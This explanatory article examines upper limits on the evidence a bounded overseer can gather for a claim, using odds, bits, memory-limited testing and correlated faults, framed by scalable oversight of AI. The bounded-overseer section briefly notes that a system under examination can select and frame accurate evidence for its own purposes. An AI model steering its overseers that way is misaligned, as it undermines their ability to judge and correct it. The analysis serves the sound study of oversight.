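# Upper Limits on the Evidence a Bounded Overseer Can Gather for a Claim

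## Measuring evidence and the limits of an overseer

An overseer is the person, group or system that must decide whether to accept a claim, such as a regulator reading a safety report, a jury, or a community of mathematicians looking at a new proof. Overseers can take in only so much data, remember only part of it and compute only some of its consequences, and they make mistakes throughout. Each of these facts limits how strongly their evidence can favour a claim over its denial. Researchers in artificial intelligence study one version of the problem called scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

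In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed. Suppose a similar AI system now reports that a proposed replacement cipher has no practical weakness, and a government must decide whether to move its networks to it. Nobody in the government could have worked this out themselves, and if the report is wrong, adversaries may read state secrets for years before anyone notices. The government therefore needs to know how much evidence would justify the move, and whether any check it can carry out could provide that much.

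### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how evidence should change a degree of belief, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 becomes odds of 9 to 1. Prior odds are the odds before the overseer sees the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In these terms the rule is a single multiplication:

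final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

I. J. Good recalls in *Weight of Evidence* that Alan Turing used this ratio for codebreaking in 1941 and called it the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. Good preferred its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a likelihood ratio of R is worth log2(R) bits. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. Good estimated that the smallest weight of evidence human judgment can perceive is about a tenth of a ban, a ratio of about 5 to 4.

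Bits can also be negative. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a traveller at an airport wonders which friend, Betty or Andrew, has come with the car. The car's colour favours Andrew by 2 to 1, a honk favours Betty by 4 to 1, and the car's early arrival favours Betty by 2 to 1. The total is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 bits for Betty, which moves the traveller from even odds to 4 to 1 for Betty. The bits can be added like this only if the observations are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false.

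Now take a claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000. An AI system that blames a failure on one particular line of a million-line program starts at about these odds, if every line is equally suspect. An overseer who wants final odds of 1,000 to 1 needs a likelihood ratio of

1,000 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 1,000,000,000

which is 29.9 bits. The first 20 or so bring the claim up to even odds. The remaining 10 bring the chance that it is false down to about 0.1 per cent.

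People can gather nearly 30 bits of evidence in ordinary conversation. In *Strong evidence is common*, Xu describes telling a stranger who asks his name that it is "Mark Xu". The prior odds that someone has that name are at most 1 to a million, but after hearing the answer, the stranger would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". The answer therefore carried a likelihood ratio of 20 million to 1, or about 24 bits.

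### Data, evidence and confidence

The word "bit" can cause confusion because it is a unit of both data and evidence. *Basic question about bits of evidence vs. bits of information*, a 2015 forum post, asks how it could take infinitely many bits of evidence to obtain one bit of information, the value of a random bit. Bits of data measure how much a message can hold, while bits of evidence measure how far the message shifts the odds of a particular claim. Thirty-three bits of evidence about how a fair coin landed give odds of more than eight billion to one, which is still short of certainty. A billion-bit report supplies no evidence for a claim if the overseer would have been equally likely to receive it whether the claim was true or false.

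A one-bit message can therefore carry a great deal of evidence. Suppose a checker outputs only "accept" or "reject", and accepts 90 per cent of true claims and one false claim in a billion. Because it so rarely accepts false claims, its "accept" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.000000001, or 900 million, which is 29.7 bits. Its "reject" is much weaker, about 3.3 bits against the claim, because it also rejects one true claim in ten.

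Mathematicians relied on verdicts of this sort in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI system Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave its length as 60,000 pages and called it basically incomprehensible. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pointed out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. An overseer who initially put the odds that a new claim was correct at 1 to 10,000 and wanted to reach 1,000 to 1 would have needed about 23 bits of evidence.

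Those bits came from one-word results, which *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) listed on the day of release. One independently written checker, nanoda, ran through the full proof in under 28 minutes and returned "accepts". That result provides 23 bits of evidence only if a false theorem would almost never receive it, and much of the community's effort went into ruling out ways that could happen. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same output, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the intended one, and checkers written in several programming languages had accepted the proof.

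Testimony from other sources can be nearly worthless as evidence. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, gives the example of asking ChatGPT about an unclear technical claim and being told it is "correct". If a chatbot approves half of all false claims, its approval supplies at most one bit. The reply also explains that a stranger's stated name is unusually strong evidence because most people are honest about their names and the prior for any particular name is tiny.

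Final confidence differs from both data and evidence because it also depends on the prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* describes a lottery with 131,115,985 tickets and a set of boxes for testing them. Each box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so each beep provides two bits of evidence. Someone who finds a ticket that sets off ten boxes has 20 bits, a likelihood ratio of about a million to one, but will still almost certainly lose, since more than a hundred losing tickets would pass the same test. Reducing the chance of error to below 1 per cent takes 34 bits.

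### How often strong evidence misleads

Evidence can favour a false claim by bad luck, but there is a limit on how often it does so strongly. Consider every observation the overseer might make whose likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is k or more. By definition, each of these is at least k times less probable if the claim is false than if it is true. Adding them together gives

P(ratio ≥ k, if false) ≤ P(ratio ≥ k, if true) ÷ k ≤ 1/k

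where the last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. So if a claim is false, correctly calculated evidence of 1,000 to 1 in its favour turns up at most once in 1,000 tries. The statistician Richard Royall called this the universal bound, and *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) quotes Royall's summary: "strong evidence cannot be misleading very often".

Turing had found a closely related fact by 1941. The average likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. Good verifies this for a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. A six then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and any other face gives 4/5. If the die is fair, the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Because the likelihood ratio is never negative and averages 1, it can reach k at most one time in k, which gives the bound again.

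The bound holds even for an overseer who watches the evidence build up and stops when it looks strongest. On a false claim, the running ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, where the expected next value always equals the present one, regardless of what came before. No stopping rule makes such a game profitable on average, so the gambler's chance of ever reaching k is at most 1/k. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this result to Jean Ville in 1939. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses it to limit the chance of a false alarm about the calibration of an AI classifier in use, no matter when or why the monitoring ends. The true error rate is often lower than the bound because evidence tends to arrive in lumps that carry the ratio past k instead of exactly to it, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications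 to E-Values* (2026) finds that the difference can be appreciable.

Read in the other direction, the bound shows what a strong result requires. An acceptance has a likelihood ratio equal to the probability of accepting the claim if it is true, divided by the false-acceptance rate, which is the probability that the procedure accepts a false claim. The first of these is at most 1. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-acceptance rate, and for a procedure that reports only a verdict this is the evidence ceiling, the largest likelihood ratio in favour of a claim that the overseer can obtain by that method. For a claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000:

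| False-acceptance rate | Most evidence an acceptance can carry | Best possible final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 1 to 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 bits | 1,000 to 1 |

Cryptographers' usual method seems to provide only modest evidence by this measure. They come to trust a system after it survives repeated attempts to break it, as Anthropic and OpenAI describe. A sound cipher survives every attack, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often a flawed cipher also survives. If attackers would miss one serious flaw in five, survival gives a likelihood ratio of 5, or 2.3 bits of evidence that the cipher is sound. The weaknesses announced in December were in systems that the internet still relied on.

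An overseer can reach a low false-acceptance rate by combining weak checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a language model about its claim, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it only when the accumulated evidence value reaches 1/δ. The person then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. If each check would pass a false claim at most half the time, 30 passes in a row bring the evidence value to a billion. If the person carries out only 90 per cent of checks correctly, the bound on the chance that a false claim passes each check rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the number of passes needed rises to 35. Zhang and colleagues warn that the evidence value is not the probability that the claim is true, and that the overseer still needs a prior to calculate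 that probability. Their guarantee also requires the bound to hold in every round, whatever went wrong in earlier ones. Where the same mistake recurs each time, there is an error floor, a part of the false-acceptance rate that more checks of the same kind do not reduce.

### How much confidence a decision needs

How strong the evidence is does not depend on the stakes, but what to do about it does. Let G be the gain from accepting the claim if it is true and L the loss from accepting it if it is false, each compared with the result of refusing. If the probability of truth is p, accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

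p ÷ (1 − p) > L ÷ G

The left side is the odds that the claim is true, so the required odds are the loss divided by the gain. If the government would lose a thousand times as much from a bad cipher as it would gain from a good one, it should require odds of 1,000 to 1 that the cipher is good before acting. Dividing the required odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must supply, and every tenfold increase in the loss adds 3.3 bits to the evidence required.

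Refusing to switch also has a downside. If the current cipher is weak, replacing it with a sound one brings a larger gain, so the required odds fall. A government in that position could reasonably switch on evidence that would be too weak if its current cipher were sound. But if no gain could compensate for the potential loss, the required odds are infinite. No overseer can meet that requirement because, as Yudkowsky argues in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, infinite certainty would take infinitely strong evidence.

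### The bounded overseer

A bounded overseer has finite input, memory, time and computing power, and a nonzero rate of error. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use the phrase for an overseer who must evaluate a more capable system with far fewer resources than the system has. Such an overseer falls short of an ideal one in several ways:

- Only a limited number of observations arrive before the decision, and a fault that would show up in the others leaves no trace.
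- The overseer decides from what it has kept in memory, which is less than what it saw.
- Its own slips and misreadings let some false claims through, and this caps the weight of any acceptance.
- The data in hand may settle the question and still take more computation to interpret than the overseer can afford.
- Other parties, sometimes including the system under examination, choose much of what the overseer sees, and Holland and colleagues show that even accurate statements leave them room to select, frame and order the evidence for purposes of their own.

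## How much evidence can be taken in and remembered

Some claims start out so improbable that a human lifetime is too short to gather the evidence for them. Yudkowsky described one in 2013, in a thought experiment called Pascal's Muggle. A stranger in an alley asks for five dollars. He says that our universe is a simulation he controls from outside, and that he will save a googolplex lives in return for the money. A googolplex is 10^(10^100). The story is almost certainly false, but a googolplex lives multiplied by any probability that people would ordinarily call tiny is still an enormous expected number of lives saved, so paying him looks like a better use of five dollars than any other.

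Complicated stories deserve low priors, but not low enough to offset a promise of a googolplex lives. A standard rule halves the prior for each extra bit it takes to specify a hypothesis, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. If the stranger had offered only a googol lives, the listener could answer that the machinery of his outer universe would take more than 332 bits to describe, which is enough halvings to cancel a factor of 10^100. Cancelling a googolplex would take more than a googol bits. The story can't plausibly be that complicated, since the number itself can be specified in a short sentence.

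The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubt. If a googolplex people exist, at most a few of them can decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that any one person is among those few is around one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky called this reduction in the prior a leverage penalty. It grows as fast as the stakes do, so the expected number of lives saved stays at about one, however many the stranger promises to save. Paying five dollars to save one life would still be worthwhile, so Yudkowsky also applied the complexity penalty.

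The stranger offers proof by tearing a hole in the sky, but the listener still refuses to believe him. With a prior of one in a googolplex, the listener would need a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex. He argues that no experience could supply it, because the chance that his neurons rearranged themselves at random and produced the same experience is greater than one in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague shows him some simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today so much leverage that he has to reject the equations too.

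### The ceiling on noisy input

The Muggle is right that his senses cannot supply a ratio of a googolplex. Suppose an overseer receives n binary signals, and each one has a probability of at least e, and at most a half, of arriving flipped, independently of the rest. Take any string of signals that the overseer might receive. The best case for the claim is that its truth would guarantee that exact string and its falsity would guarantee the exact opposite. If the claim is true, the string then arrives intact with probability at most (1 − e)^n. If the claim is false, every signal has to flip, which happens with probability at least e^n. So

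likelihood ratio ≤ ((1 − e) ÷ e)^n

The limit also holds for an overseer who chooses where to look next based on earlier signals, because each new signal still has a probability between e and 1 − e of giving the reading it does, whatever came before. The limit is n × log2((1 − e) ÷ e) bits of evidence. It grows in proportion to the number of signals but only with the logarithm of their reliability, so making every signal a thousand times more reliable adds about 10 bits per signal.

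Yudkowsky assumed that someone receives a megabit a second for a century, with an error probability of at least one in a trillion for each bit. A century lasts about 3.2 billion seconds, so n is about 3.2 × 10^15, and each bit contributes a factor of at most 10^12. The ceiling is therefore about 10^(4 × 10^16). Yudkowsky gave 10^(10^26) as an absurdly generous limit, which overstates the exponent by a factor of more than two billion. His conclusion still holds, because a googolplex is 10^(10^100). Someone receiving a megabit a second at that error rate would need more than 10^85 years to reach a googolplex.

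Even so, Yudkowsky did not think people should behave like the Muggle. He considered a listener who simply follows Bayes' rule. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable when the stranger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex, and the expected benefit of paying becomes a billion lives. This listener hands over the five dollars while still almost certain that the stranger is lying, which Yudkowsky found suspiciously clever. On seeing the hole in the sky, he would instead doubt the tiny prior. People with sound priors should hardly ever meet evidence of ten billion to one for something they had singled out in advance and rated at one in 10^100. If they do, they have probably miscalculated the prior or misjudged the evidence.

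Yudkowsky admits that this is incoherent by strict Bayesian standards, under which nobody may go back and change a prior because of what they saw later. He argues that a reasoner with limited computing power has not worked out everything its own assumptions imply, and a shocking observation can expose a mistake in them. He insists that the observation must really happen. If imagining the hole in the sky were enough to raise the prior, the stranger could collect his money just by describing it. This requirement looks like the weakest part of the reply, since a listener who already knows that seeing the hole would change his mind seems to admit that his prior is too low today.

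If an overseer's prior odds on a claim are far below 1 divided by the evidence ceiling, no evidence it can gather will make the claim probable. Such a low prior is reasonable only if the argument behind it is extraordinarily reliable, and few arguments are that reliable.

### What an hour of reading can supply

A megabit a second is far more than a person can use. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of the past century and found that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. An advanced typist, for example, hits 10 keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. One champion inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which meant identifying one of 2^65 possible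 arrangements at a rate of 11.8 bits a second.

These rates count only information relevant to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines the measure as how much uncertainty about the eventual outcome of their behaviour a person can eliminate each second. For a typist, this includes the choice of key but not the exact force of the keystroke. Zheng and Meister could find no convincing account of how people might also absorb a great deal unconsciously. In their best-documented case, kittens raised among vertical stripes rewired part of their visual cortex, and Zheng and Meister estimate that the kittens learned roughly two bits.

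Suppose, then, that an overseer reads a report for an hour at 10 bits a second and misreads 1 per cent of the bits. This is a cautious speed, since Zheng and Meister's own table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second. The overseer receives 36,000 bits, and each can multiply the odds by at most 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, which is 6.6 bits of evidence. The ceiling for the hour is

99^36,000 ≈ 10^72,000

or about 239,000 bits of evidence. The 30 bits that would take a claim from a million to one against to a thousand to one in favour could in principle arrive in the first half-second.

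No real report comes close to this ceiling. To reach it, a report would have to be one fixed sequence of bits if the claim were true and the exact opposite sequence if it were false. The formula also assumes that errors affect each bit independently, but some errors affect all of an overseer's inputs together. Still, the calculation shows that a lack of raw input rarely stops an overseer from reaching a justified conclusion.

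Memorising a pack of cards is a measured example of the same point. Fifty-two cards can lie in about 10^68 different orders, and the 2018 record for memorising one in competition was 12.74 seconds. Anyone who checks a shuffled pack carefully becomes nearly certain of an order that had a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68. By coincidence, that is also Yudkowsky's estimate of the leverage penalty in a universe of ordinary size. He estimated that about 10^80 centuries of future life might depend on the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived, which puts the prior probability of being one of them at around 10^-68. He thought a person could get enough evidence to overcome that penalty by looking around the room.

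Xu argues that strong evidence is common, and gives examples beyond the 24 bits in a stranger's name. A Wikipedia page is very strong evidence about a country's capital, as is Mathematica's output about the value of an expression. Xu adds that working through Bayes' rule explicitly might bias people towards middling values, and that extraordinary evidence may be more common than they think.

Answers of the same length can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. *Weak Evidence is Common* gives the example of someone who says "no" when asked whether they are evil, which provides only about one bit because evil people would say it too. Longer records can also be weak evidence, for similar reasons. Xu suggests that a trader needs evidence of only 200 to 1 to be 50 per cent sure of being in the top 1 per cent, and that this might be easy to get. Satvik Beri, who works in data science,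 replied that a strategy that does well for a year often does no better than average the next, and that hedge fund managers' results over five years hardly predict their later ones. Xu answered that he had not specified what kind of record would be enough. Beri's point still applies to anyone who counts every profitable day as separate evidence.

In the same discussion, Marcello Herreshoff argued that strong evidence more often makes an improbable claim worth considering than it makes a plausible claim nearly certain. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence. Looking at a licence can raise the hypothesis "this is Mark Xu" from odds of a million to one against to very likely, but never above 99.9 per cent, however closely anyone looks.

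### A memory with a fixed number of states

An overseer can decide only from what they remember, however much evidence they have taken in. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out exactly how much a small memory reduces accuracy in the simplest kind of test. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys their result and the research that followed it.

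Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the overseer may watch as many tosses as they like. Their memory has only S possible states. After each toss, a fixed rule determines the next state using only the current state and the toss, and each state has a verdict attached. Ten states amount to 3.3 bits of memory, and 32 states to five bits.

Hellman and Cover's machine arranges the states in a row, with "40 per cent" as the verdict at the bottom and "60 per cent" at the top. It works like this:

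1. In the middle of the row, heads moves the memory up one state and tails moves it down one.
2. At the top, further heads change nothing. Tails moves the memory down only with a very small probability δ, which takes a separate source of randomness.
3. At the bottom the same rule applies in reverse.

The memory rarely leaves the two ends of the row, so it spends nearly all its time at one or the other. In the long run, it crosses each gap in the row upwards as often as downwards. The 60 per cent coin lands heads 1.5 times as often as tails, so the memory spends 1.5 times as long in each position as in the one below, apart from factors of δ at the two ends, which cancel. It therefore spends 1.5^(S − 1) times as long at the top as at the bottom, and the share of time it spends on the wrong verdict is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5^(S − 1)).

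For any two sources of samples, let g be the largest likelihood ratio that a single sample can give in favour of one source, multiplied by the largest it can give in favour of the other. For these coins g is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Hellman and Cover proved that the smallest possible error, counting whichever of the two sources gives the worse result, is

error = 1 ÷ (1 + √(g^(S − 1)))

and that their machine comes as close to this as one likes as δ shrinks. For sources with more than two kinds of sample, the machine moves only on the most telling sample in each direction and ignores the rest.

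With two states the error is 0.40, the same as if the overseer looked at only one toss. With 10 states it is 0.025, and with 32 it is about 3.5 in a million. An overseer with unlimited memory could match the 10-state machine by counting heads for about 90 tosses. The 10-state machine needs many more tosses to reach that error, because a smaller δ also makes it slower to leave a wrong verdict.

The error rate depends heavily on what the overseer chooses to remember. Five bits of memory could instead hold the first five tosses exactly, but a majority vote among five tosses is wrong 32 per cent of the time. Counting also takes a lot of memory, because the overseer has to track both the number of heads and the number of tosses so far. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) gives a bound that works out at more than a thousand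 states for a count over 90 tosses. The random stickiness at the ends also matters. A plain 10-state counter that leaves the end states as readily as any other, and decides by which half of the row it is in, is wrong 12 per cent of the time.

Hellman and Cover's proof that no machine can do better also limits how much evidence a verdict can carry. We can order the states by the ratio of the time the memory spends in each under one coin to the time it spends there under the other. Under either coin, the memory must move from the lower part of the list to the upper part as often as it moves back. Since no single toss favours either coin by more than 1.5 to 1, the ratios for neighbouring states can differ by a factor of at most g. The ratios for the first and last states can therefore differ by a factor of at most g^(S − 1), and no verdict can carry a likelihood ratio greater than that. With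 10 states and these coins, the limit is about 1,480, or 10.5 bits, and each extra state adds 1.2 bits.

The machine with equal errors gets only about half of those bits, because it divides the available separation between its two verdicts. An overseer who mainly fears accepting a false claim can do better. Suppose the claim is that the coin is the 60 per cent one. If the 10-state memory leaves its top state 38 times as readily as its bottom one, the machine accepts a true claim only half the time. But its false-acceptance rate falls from 1 in 39 to 1 in 1,479, so an acceptance carries 9.5 bits of evidence instead of 5.3.

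### Clocks and coin flips

The theorem covers machines that apply the same rule at every toss and can act at random. The bound no longer holds if the rule can change over time. Cover had already found a rule of this kind with only four states, whose error shrinks to zero. Jack Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three.

Cover's rule stores its current guess and whether the current run of identical tosses is unbroken. It divides the tosses into blocks, testing alternately for all heads and all tails, and changes its guess only when a whole block succeeds. The blocks slowly get longer. If the i-th block of each kind lasts about log2(i) tosses, the 60 per cent coin gives all heads in a heads block with probability about 1 ÷ i^0.74 and all tails in a tails block with probability about 1 ÷ i^1.32. The heads probabilities have an infinite sum, so heads blocks keep succeeding for ever.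 The tails probabilities have a finite sum, so tails blocks succeed only a finite number of times. Once a heads block succeeds after the last successful tails block, the guess stays right.

The rule depends on which block it is in, and Cover acknowledged that this information comes from outside the memory. Storing the clock in the memory would take an ever-growing number of states. Berg and colleagues leave such machines out of their survey for this reason. Human overseers, though, have calendars and case files, so a theorem about a closed memory will often be too pessimistic about them.

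Randomness also matters, because a machine that cannot act at random cannot make its end states arbitrarily hard to leave. The rarest event that can move it out of one is a run of particular samples. Berg and colleagues cite a result of Hellman and Cover that, for any fixed number of states, there are problems on which every machine without randomness is barely better than guessing, while one with randomness is almost always right. Lacking randomness does much less harm when the task is to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 from one that does so with probability 0.4. With large memories, the best randomised machine then halves its error with about every 1.7 extra states, and a known design without randomness does so with about every 2.2.

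### Samples chosen by an adversary

So far the coin has had a fixed bias. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, let an adversary choose a new bias before every toss. The adversary must choose from one set of biases if the claim is true and from another if it is false. It knows whether the claim is true, and it sees every past toss and every past state of the overseer's memory.

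This power helps the adversary surprisingly little. Managoli and Prabhakaran prove that Hellman and Cover's formula still holds, to within one state, if g is set to its smallest value over all pairs with one member from each set. The adversary can do nearly all the possible damage by picking the two most similar sources and sticking to them, without looking at the overseer's memory. For coins the formula is exact. If a true claim means a bias of 0.6 or more and a false one means 0.4 or less, the closest pair is 0.6 and 0.4, and 10 states still give an error of 2.5 per cent.

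However, the overseer may need a more complicated machine. In one of Managoli and Prabhakaran's examples, each sample is a, b or c. If the claim is true, all three are equally likely. If it is false, the adversary may choose any distribution in which the probability of a plus twice the probability of b equals one half. Whether a or b is better evidence for the claim depends on which distribution the adversary chooses. A machine that moves up only on b, and down on c, guarantees the equivalent of g = 3. Also moving up on a random third of the a's raises the guarantee to 4, the best possible value.

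An adversary does most harm when the two sets nearly touch. If the closest biases are 0.51 and 0.49, g falls to 1.083 and 10 states leave an error of 41 per cent:

| States | Bits of memory | Error, 0.6 against 0.4 | Error, 0.51 against 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 49% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.5% | 41% |
| 32 | 5 | 0.00035% | 22% |
| 256 | 8 | about 10^-43 % | 0.0037% |

The last row shows that this kind of test needs very little memory. The error falls exponentially with the number of states, and the number of states doubles with every extra bit, so one byte is enough even for the harder pair of coins. The adversary is also weaker than many real ones, because it can only pick from sets that the overseer knows in advance. A party who chooses which arguments the overseer hears has much more freedom.

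Memory becomes a serious constraint when the evidence comes from combining many observations. In parity learning, the learner has to find a hidden string of d binary digits. Each observation gives a random set of positions and reveals whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A learner can store about d observations, using about d² bits of memory, and solve them as simultaneous equations. Ran Raz proved that any learner with fewer than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) observations.

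A learner with a million bits of memory, about the size of a small photograph, can work out a hidden string of 1,000 digits from roughly 1,000 observations. With less than 40,000 bits, it needs more than a trillion observations, which would take about 35,000 years at one a second. Real documents are seldom this hard, but a reviewer faces a similar difficulty if a flaw shows up only when they combine hundreds of scattered passages, none of which looks wrong by itself.

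## Why an overseer's own errors cap the evidence

The limit of 10^72,000 for an hour's reading holds only if mistakes are independent, and many are not. A reader who has misunderstood a definition misreads every sentence that uses it, and a program with a bug gives the same wrong answer each time it runs. When one fault can affect everything the overseer sees, the limit on the evidence can fall to a thousand to one or less.

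### The ceiling set by a single fault

Suppose a claim is false, and let f be the probability that some fault makes the overseer's checks give the same favourable results anyway. The limit on a single verdict, 1 divided by its false-acceptance rate, then extends to the whole series of results:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ f

This formula does not include the number of checks, so repeating a check raises the ceiling only if it makes the fault less likely to get through the whole series.

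If f = 0.001, the evidence can multiply the odds by at most 1,000. Prior odds of 1 to 100 can then rise to at most 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent confidence. To reach 99 per cent, the overseer would have to reduce f to about 1 in 10,000.

An earlier example had 30 checks, each of which would pass a false claim half the time, building up a ratio of about a billion. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes every check pass. If true claims always pass, the false-acceptance rate after k checks is 0.999 × (1/2)^k + 0.001. For a claim that starts at 1 to 100, this gives:

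| Passes in a row | Likelihood ratio without the fault | Likelihood ratio with the fault | Probability of truth with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 84% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 999 | 91% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1,000 | 91% |

The first ten passes supply nine bits of evidence, and the next twenty add only one more. The error floor is 0.001, and the overseer can lower it only by making the fault rarer or adding a different kind of check.

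### When agreement becomes suspicious

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that extra agreement can make a claim less likely. Its example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong result 30 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added the element to their clay. Half of these pots are British, and they test positive 90 per cent of the time.

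In this model, one positive result makes the pot about 70 per cent likely to be British, and five in a row make it 95 per cent likely. Confidence then falls to 90 per cent after ten positives and 62 per cent after twenty, and eventually approaches 50 per cent. Because the test is unreliable, an uncontaminated British pot would test positive twenty times in a row only about once in 1,250 tries. A contaminated pot would do so about once in eight, so contamination becomes the better explanation even though it is rare.

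Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to identity parades, in which police ask a witness to pick out the culprit from a line of people. Their error rates come from an experiment in which witnesses identified a guilty person 52 per cent of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80 per cent of witnesses still chose somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line of six would be chosen about 13 per cent of the time. The hidden fault is a biased parade, for example one where only the suspect fits the description. Gunn and colleagues assume that witnesses at such a parade choose the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

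Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 1 per cent of parades are biased. Confidence in guilt then peaks at 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls with a fourth, so it never reaches 95 per cent. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. These results depend on the bias affecting every witness. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice police might run the parade properly for some witnesses and badly for others. They also suspect that bias is more common than 1 per cent.

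The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this analysis. It tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all 23 voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues use modern estimates of jury accuracy and assume that judges in a biased trial vote to convict 95 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of trials are biased, the probability of guilt after a unanimous vote is only 59 per cent by their formula. It rises to 79 per cent with one dissent and 95 per cent with two. The formula treats the votes as otherwise independent, which they could hardly have been after the judges had discussed the case.

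The effect of more agreeing results depends on whether a true claim or a fault would produce them more reliably. A contaminated pot tests positive more often than an ordinary British one, so a long unbroken run of positives points to contamination. If a true claim and a fault would both produce a pass every time, as in the table above, further passes change nothing and confidence levels off. If a fault would produce passes less reliably than a true claim, a long enough run of passes rules out the fault, and the ceiling on confidence keeps rising. Confidence can also fall and then recover, as it would if the laboratory test still worked a little on contaminated pots, because enough results would eventually show where even those pots came from.

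### A memory fault in a test for primes

In Gunn and colleagues' last example, extra agreement stops helping but does no harm. Many cryptographic systems need large prime numbers, and sometimes a computer has to check a number supplied by an adversary. The computer can use the Rabin-Miller test, which a prime always passes. A composite number, which is a product of smaller numbers, passes each round with probability at most a quarter. After 64 rounds, the probability of accepting a composite number is at most 4^-64, or 2^-128, which cryptographers usually consider safe.

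That calculation assumes that the computer works. In a simple program that tests for primes by division, Gunn and colleagues found that the machine instructions for returning "prime" and "composite" differed by a single bit. They assumed that a Rabin-Miller program also contains at least one bit that would make it accept every composite number if it flipped. From Google's records of memory failures, they estimated that any given bit flips with a probability of about 10^-19 each second. If the program stays in memory for a month, the probability p that this bit has flipped reaches 2.6 × 10^-13. The false-acceptance rate after k rounds is then

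4^-k × (1 − p) + p

By the 21st round, the memory fault is about as likely as a failure of the mathematics. The later rounds together add at most about one bit of evidence, so the ceiling is about 42 bits instead of the nominal 128. The actual false-acceptance rate is more than 2^80 times the nominal rate.

Engineers can lower this floor by adding a single bit that detects flips. Checking it ten times a second brings the rate down to 2^-108, and stronger error-correcting memory removes almost all of the problem. But an ordinary programming mistake is surely far more likely than 2.6 × 10^-13, so the real ceiling for most software must be well below 42 bits.

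### When the argument itself is flawed

Arguments can have hidden faults too. If a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, and write

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

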